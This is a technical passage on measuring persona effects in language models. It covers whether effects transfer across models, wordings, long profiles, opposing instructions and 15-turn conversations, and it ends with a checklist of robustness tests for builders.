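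Using one model's gains for another can make predictions worse even when the two sets of gains look similar. Suppose one model's gains for two attributes are 1.1 and 0.9, and another's are 0.9 and 1.1. Their correlation, calculated without subtracting the average first, is 0.98 because all four numbers are close to 1. But borrowing the gains reverses which attribute has the larger one. If both attributes had equal effects before training, the borrowed gains would produce about four times the squared error of a shared gain of 1.

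A more flexible method fitted two numbers to the new pair, so the borrowed pattern could be dropped when it didn't help. This removed the significant losses, but the method did not significantly outperform shared scaling in any case. Much of the apparent success of transfer can therefore come from adjusting to the new model. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 are post-trained versions of the same pretrained model, yet neither's gains significantly improved predictions for the other.

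Builders more often want to know whether persona effects themselves match between models than how training changes them, which is what gains describe. When the researchers predicted one post-trained model's effects from another's, again with one multiplier, the median Q² was 0.47 and the highest was 0.70, between Tülu and Llama. Persona effects are therefore considerably similar across models, but at the median about half of their squared size remains unexplained. A second suite built from the same pretrained model is a weaker test of generality than one built from another model family.

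How strongly a model responds to personas is a poor guide to choosing a starting model if the personas are supposed to represent people. In six of eight comparisons with US survey answers, the model version that responded more strongly matched the answers less well. Adjusting how extreme the probabilities were nearly removed this disadvantage, but it couldn't correct the direction of differences between groups, which the models got right only 57% to 70% of the time on a separate set of questions.

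### Changing the wording

Rewording a test takes much less work than rebuilding a suite, and it can change the results almost as much. Zhou and colleagues reworded their prompts so that the model predicted what a described person would choose, instead of answering as that person. They compared rescaling the old gains by a single multiplier with refitting the gains under the new wording. Refitting was significantly better than rescaling in all six pairs tested, by 0.8 to 3.9 points, but significantly better than the more flexible method in only three.

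Another version of the test uses only the post-trained model, which is closer to what a builder would do. The researchers measured each persona effect under the old wording and used it to predict the effect under the new wording. The table gives Q² on new questions, as a percentage.

| Model | Old effects unchanged | Old effects with one multiplier | Separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 68.5 | 71.5 | 74.9 |
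| OLMo-3 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 73.0 | 79.2 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3 | 27.9 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 75.1 | 76.2 | 77.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 80.6 | 81.6 | 83.9 |

In five of the six models, the old effects predicted most of the new ones without any adjustment. The exception was Qwen3, where a single multiplier raised the score from 28% to 81%, so the rewording changed the overall size of its persona effects far more than their pattern. If a researcher tested Qwen3's agreeable persona with one wording and its anxious persona with the other, the comparison would mostly reflect the wording. Even separate multipliers left 16% to 25% unexplained, which suggests that rewording also changed effects differently from question to question.

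Other changes did less harm. When the researchers replaced only the worked examples in the prompt, the old pattern still outperformed shared scaling in four of six pairs. In a separate study of 16 psychological attributes, gains fitted with a persona from one country were still useful for personas from other countries in all five models tested. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 3% to 15% of the squared size of the effects, so a suite with small effects should use both orders.

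Gains refitted on only eight questions per attribute did worse than borrowed ones in every setting, because they mostly fitted noise. They overtook the borrowed gains at 16 to 32 questions in 11 of the 12 settings. Pulling the new gains towards a common value helped when data was scarce, but pulling them towards the old pattern instead gave no detectable advantage.

All these results come from the probability of the first letter of an answer. A persona could have a different effect on a decision that the model reaches after several paragraphs of reasoning.

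### One trait in a long description

A test prompt often describes a persona in one sentence, while a product may use several pages. Zhou and colleagues tested single traits within detailed profiles of invented people, either by inserting the trait or by replacing one field of the profile. The longest profile made a prompt of about 3,800 tokens. In pretrained models, the trait kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. In the three post-trained models with published results, it kept about 9% to 13%.

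The experiment can't show whether the other facts about the person outweighed the trait or whether the model gave less weight to one line in a long prompt. Testing the trait with equally long but irrelevant text would help separate these explanations. Either way, "you are very agreeable" may not have the same effect inside a company's full system prompt.

Rounding error can also distort effects this small. Models often run with less precise numbers to save memory. For the pretrained Qwen2.5, switching to more precise numbers typically changed the profile effects by 0.079 in log odds, which is more than the effects' own typical size of 0.064. Rerunning some of the questions at higher precision would show whether a small persona effect is partly rounding error.

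### Instructions to be the opposite type

A user or a company may also give a trained member instructions that conflict with its persona. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving their Thinking members the Feeling prompt and their Feeling members the Thinking prompt. For each task, they compared how often the starting model, the trained member, and the trained member with the opposing prompt gave one chosen answer. They counted the persona's influence as retained if the trained member shifted from the starting model in the same direction with and without the opposing prompt, and as reversed if the directions were opposite.

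They report that 102 of 138 comparisons (73.9%) kept their direction, and conclude that the influence of trained personas persists. But they also count a comparison as keeping its direction when either shift is exactly zero. For example, both Llama models always took the earlier of two payments, even with the opposing instruction. Four of the 102 comparisons come from this case, although they show no persona effect.

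The complete results contain 26 such zeros. The next table leaves them out.

| Kind of task | Retained, as published | Retained, without zero shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a situation | 33 of 42 (78.6%) | 31 of 40 (77.5%) |
| Deciding alone | 44 of 64 (68.8%) | 30 of 50 (60.0%) |
| Deciding with others | 25 of 32 (78.1%) | 15 of 22 (68.2%) |
| All tasks | 102 of 138 (73.9%) | 76 of 112 (67.9%) |

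Retention is more common than reversal, but about half the comparisons would count as retained if the direction were random. The 112 comparisons come from only eight members, each trained once, and several tasks are variants of one another. Liu and colleagues did not test the retention rate for significance.

A shift can keep its direction while becoming much smaller. When choosing between two gambling machines, Llama 3.2 3B's Feeling member picked the less-tried one 31.3% of the time, and the Thinking instruction raised that to 66.3%. The shift counts as retained because the starting model's rate was still higher, at 74.3%, although the instruction removed most of the gap.

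Using the starting model without instructions as the baseline can also make a prompt's effect look like an effect of training. Both personality prompts reduced "unclear" readings, as Thinking training did. In Llama 3.2 3B, the Feeling prompt alone cut these readings from 23.9% to 5.8%. A Thinking member told to act as a Feeling type could therefore seem to keep its trained tendency when the prompt was responsible.

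A fairer comparison gives the same instruction to the starting model and the trained member. In the machine task, the starting model with the Thinking prompt chose the less-tried machine 78.6% of the time, 12.3 percentage points more than the Feeling member with that prompt. The original gap was 43 points, so about 29% of the effect remained. Across the published results, this gap and the original one are both nonzero in roughly 100 comparisons, and about 90% of those keep the trained direction. This is better evidence of persistence than the published rate, though it measures something slightly different. Training usually still pushes decisions the same way under an opposing instruction, but often not far enough to outweigh it.

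Some trained members' decisions still differed by a wide margin under an opposing instruction, but the questionnaire shows almost none of this difference. With the Feeling prompt, the Thinking version of Llama 3.2 3B chose 42 Feeling answers out of 46, compared with 18 without the prompt. The starting model chose 43 with the same prompt. In all three models tested this way, trained members differed from their starting model by at most three answers when both had the opposing instruction. A persona check based on a questionnaire would therefore wrongly suggest that the instruction had replaced the persona.

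### Fifteen turns of conversation

*Persona Cartography* tested whether a persona lasts through a 15-turn conversation. The researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B less open, using a system prompt, a trained adapter or *activation capping*, a form of steering that limits the model's internal activity along a chosen direction. A judge model scored the openness of each reply.

The system prompt lowered openness at first, but the score drifted back towards the unmodified model's. It stayed low with the adapter and with activation capping. Replies remained slightly more coherent with the adapter than with capping.

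One explanation is that a system prompt becomes a smaller part of the text as the conversation grows, while an adapter affects every word the model writes. Differences in persona strength could also have contributed, because the researchers did not equalise strength across the three methods before comparing them. A weak persona may fade sooner than a strong one, whichever method produced it. *Personascope* found that a system prompt can produce a deep persona in GPT-4.1, but most of its test items were short, so this doesn't settle whether such a persona lasts through a long conversation.

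The test also covers only one trait, in one direction, on one model, with two runs of ten conversations for each condition. If the change from the first turn to the last had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across conversations, on the judge's scale from −4 to 4, the standard error for 20 conversations would be 1.5 / √20, or 0.34 points. The trained member could then have drifted by about 0.7 points without a significant result. A claim that a persona doesn't drift, like a claim that capabilities match, needs an equivalence margin set in advance.

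Repeating the persona prompt before every reply may prevent drift. Liu and colleagues did this in their interactive tasks, so their results for prompted members don't show what happens when a model receives the prompt only once. A builder who repeats the persona prompt needs to repeat the control member's neutral prompt equally often.

### Tests to run before claiming a general effect

The cheapest test is to measure the same persona contrast under several wordings. Suppose the agreeable member accepts more poor offers than the disagreeable one under each of five wordings, by 8, 5, 11, 2 and 9 percentage points. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 3.5. There are two useful intervals:

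average effect = 7 ± 2.78 × 3.5 / √5, or about 2.6 to 11.4 points

effect under one new wording = 7 ± 2.78 × 3.5 × √(1 + 1/5), or about −4 to 18 points

With five wordings, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78. The builder can claim that agreeableness raises acceptance on average across wordings like these, but not that it will do so under a new wording. Asking more questions in the same five wordings would barely narrow the second interval.

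A full set of tests would also change the model, the instructions and the length of the conversation:

1. Write at least five versions of the test that differ in phrasing, answer format and the order of the options. Give every version to every member, and calculate the persona contrast within each version before averaging.
2. Rebuild the high, low and control members from a model with different pretraining. Predict the direction of each effect beforehand, then measure its size again instead of scaling the old result.
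3. Give all members, including the control, the same neutral instruction and then the same opposing one. Report how much of the original gap remains, and leave out tasks on which there was no gap to begin with.
4. Place the persona inside a system prompt as long as the one a real product would use, and repeat the persona check there.
5. Put the decision at turns 1, 5 and 15 of a conversation. In one version, every member receives identical earlier turns, which shows whether length alone weakens the persona. In another, each member writes its own replies, which is more realistic but lets the conversations diverge.
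6. Repeat the most important of these tests on new training runs.

Few builders can test every combination. Five wordings, two models, three instructions and three conversation lengths would make 90 conditions for each member of the suite. Changing one thing at a time from a standard condition takes only ten: the standard, four more wordings, one more model, two more instructions and two more lengths. This design misses effects that appear only when changes are combined. For example, a persona may persist through a long conversation or an opposing instruction, but not both together. If that combination will occur when people use the product, it is worth adding as an eleventh condition.
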